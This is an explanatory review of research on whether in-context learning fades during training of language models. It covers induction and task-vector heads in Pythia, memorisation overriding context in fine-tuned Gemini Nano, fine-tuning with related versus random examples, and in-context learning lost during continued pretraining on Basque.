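If in-context learning faded in language models, the circuits behind it might weaken too. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning in large models as well as small ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them with attention heads that produce a task vector. (An attention head is a single attention operation. Yin and Steinhardt call the task vectors "function vectors".)

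They identified the two kinds of head as follows:

- For induction heads, they repeated a string of 50 random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that had followed the current one before.
- For task-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples became useless. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how far this restored the correct answer.

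In twelve language models, disabling task-vector heads harmed performance on prompts with ten examples much more than disabling induction heads did. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads that weren't also task-vector heads did no more harm than disabling random heads. Earlier studies had mostly measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads mattered more for that measure in all but the smallest models, which explains much of the disagreement with those studies.

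In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and task-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. The induction heads' scores rose sharply, then leveled off or fell slightly, while the task-vector heads kept getting stronger. Many task-vector heads had started as induction heads, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Accuracy on prompts with examples kept rising until the end of training.

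This resembles the switch from an induction head to a task-vector circuit on Markov chains, except that the switch made those models worse at new chains, while Pythia's performance improved. The decline of some induction heads is therefore not a sign that in-context learning is fading. But the rising accuracy doesn't prove that the models got better at learning new rules, because the test tasks were familiar ones, such as finding antonyms, and the improvement might come partly from recognizing and performing known tasks better.

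### Is there evidence of a lasting loss?

Nobody seems to have found a large language model that permanently lost ordinary in-context learning while still training on the same mix of text, but the search has been limited. Niu and colleagues point out that most research on how in-context learning develops has used very small transformers or artificial data, and only some developers release their checkpoints.

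The clearest lasting loss of in-context learning is on words that a model has never seen. Anand and colleagues studied the MultiBERTs, language models trained on books and Wikipedia. They took sentences such as "The dog is happy", replaced the noun and the adjective with random embeddings, and tested whether a simple classifier could tell the noun from the adjective using the model's internal vectors. Accuracy peaked early in training and had dropped to chance by the end.

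One test of Pythia-1.4B used the syllogism "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are ...", where the model had to rank Z above Y. With ordinary letters, accuracy approached 100%. With a random embedding for X, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below chance, so the model lost the ability to use an unfamiliar symbol while it got better at the syllogism with familiar ones.

The general method may have survived this loss. In a small model trained on a similar problem, Anand and colleagues found that the embeddings of nouns and adjectives had moved far from their random starting vectors. Later layers may have adapted to trained embeddings and stopped working with others. The loss also has limited practical effect, because language models split most new words into familiar pieces. It matters mainly for tokens that hardly occurred in training, which are known to produce bizarre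 answers.

The MultiBERTs also shifted towards relying on their weights when tested on real words. In sentences such as "The happy is dog", where a word's position conflicts with its usual part of speech, they relied more and more on the usual part of speech. This works for most text, because "happy" is nearly always an adjective.

### When do the weights win?

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* offers a theory of when this happens. (Its first author is Bryan Chan. Stephanie Chan led the earlier experiments on bursty data.) In the theory, a model makes two predictions for every input and combines them:

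a × in-weights prediction + (1 − a) × in-context prediction

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each input. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that standard gradient-based methods can learn to choose the prediction with the lower error for a given input.

The in-weights predictor learns each item separately. After n examples of an item, its loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most about

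(K − 1)/2 × (ln n)/n

where K is the number of possible labels. This goes to zero as n grows. The in-context predictor averages the labels in the context and gives more weight to items that resemble the query. Because its attention can't be perfectly sharp, irrelevant labels always keep some weight, and more training doesn't remove this error.

Suppose four of eight examples in the context are irrelevant. With the limit on sharpness that the researchers use in their illustration, the irrelevant labels keep at least 12% of the weight, and the in-context predictor's loss can't fall below about 0.13. With ten possible labels and almost no noise, the bound for the in-weights predictor falls below that after roughly 200 examples of the item. Predicting from the context therefore works better for rare items than for common ones, which are better predicted from the weights. In-context learning is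 transient because every item in a fixed collection eventually becomes common.

Experiments with small transformers mostly agreed with the theory. In-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, and it lasted when the inputs were too noisy for memorizing to work. However, the transformer lost in-context learning when it was trained on handwritten characters with heavy noise. The theory doesn't predict this, because a network trained to rely on its weights never had a lower error than one trained with useful contexts.

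In ordinary text, a language model has no useful context at the beginning of a document, so it has to rely on its weights. Later, the context often helps. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest that a model that learns to rely on its weights could also do so on similar inputs where the context would work equally well. But by the same reasoning, the context should remain useful for a name or a fact that occurs in only one document, because the model never gets enough examples to memorize it. This may be one reason in-context learning lasts in language models.

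### Teaching a model eight addresses

Bryan Chan and colleagues also tested whether memorizing could override the context in Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights. They trained it further on eight questions about where someone lives, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?", with the answer "Kingston". Four of the questions paired real names with real cities, and the other four used random strings of letters for both. Nothing in the questions hinted at the answers, so the model had to memorize them. It learned all four real pairs but only two of the invented ones.

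Then they added a sentence before the question that gave a different city, such as "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg." The original model answered "Kjheergg" for all eight people. The further trained model did so for only four. It gave the memorized city for two people and a garbled name that matched neither city for the other two. For Kaitlyn, the probability of "Kjheergg" fell from almost 100% to about 8%, while the probability of "Kingston" rose to 89%.

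The researchers describe this as evidence that in-context learning can be transient in real language models. The result supports that claim less strongly than they suggest, because the further training consisted only of questions without useful context. When the stated city was Toronto, the model almost always followed the context, so it had not lost the ability to use context in general.

### Related and unrelated examples

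This further training, called fine-tuning, can also weaken in-context learning when every training prompt contains examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, database queries and the conversion of sentences into formal commands. They put up to five solved examples before each problem and varied how closely the examples resembled it.

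They tracked in-context learning by placing a paraphrase of the test sentence, with its correct translation, among random examples. To track in-weights learning, they checked whether the model gave similar translations with random examples and with none. They also paired the translations in the context with the wrong sentences to see whether the model would still copy them.

| Examples during fine-tuning | In-context learning | In-weights learning | Blind copying |
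|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Declined steadily | Grew steadily | Declined |
| Similar to the problem | Stayed about the same or improved | Weaker | More frequent |
| A mixture of both | Stayed about the same or improved | Nearly as strong as with random examples | Declined |

Models fine-tuned with random examples in their prompts learned to ignore the context. When a closely related example was available, they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Models fine-tuned with similar examples used the context but often did worse when nothing in it was related to the problem. The most reliable mixture included prompts with one related example among unrelated ones, so the model had to learn which one to use.

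These results resemble the effect of bursty data on small transformers. They are also the closest match to transience in a language model, because with random examples the ability to learn in context declined steadily while the training data stayed the same. But the fine-tuning data covered a single task with mostly useless contexts, whereas the original training used a broad mix of text.

### A new language

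Changing the language of the training text can damage in-context learning much faster. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued training English-centered models on Basque text, with or without 20% English mixed in. They tested in-context learning with patterns that need no language, such as "85, 24, 63: 85", where the model has to infer that the answer is the largest number. Picking a random item from each list would score about 31%.

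| Model | Before | After Basque and English | After Basque only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.7% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.2% | 47.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.9% | 50.2% | 43.6% |

When Llama 2 7B was trained on Basque alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero within the first few steps, then recovered slowly and only in part. Its weights also moved much further from their starting values than when the training data included English. Including English for just the first tenth of training kept accuracy at 42.9%, so the damage came from the sudden change at the start. Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted Basque far better than the Llama 2 models before this training, lost almost no accuracy.

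The models' perplexity on Basque text did not show whether they had kept their ability to learn in context. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Elhady and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B reached a perplexity of 2.82 with English and 2.79 without, even though the version without English had lost much of its in-context learning.
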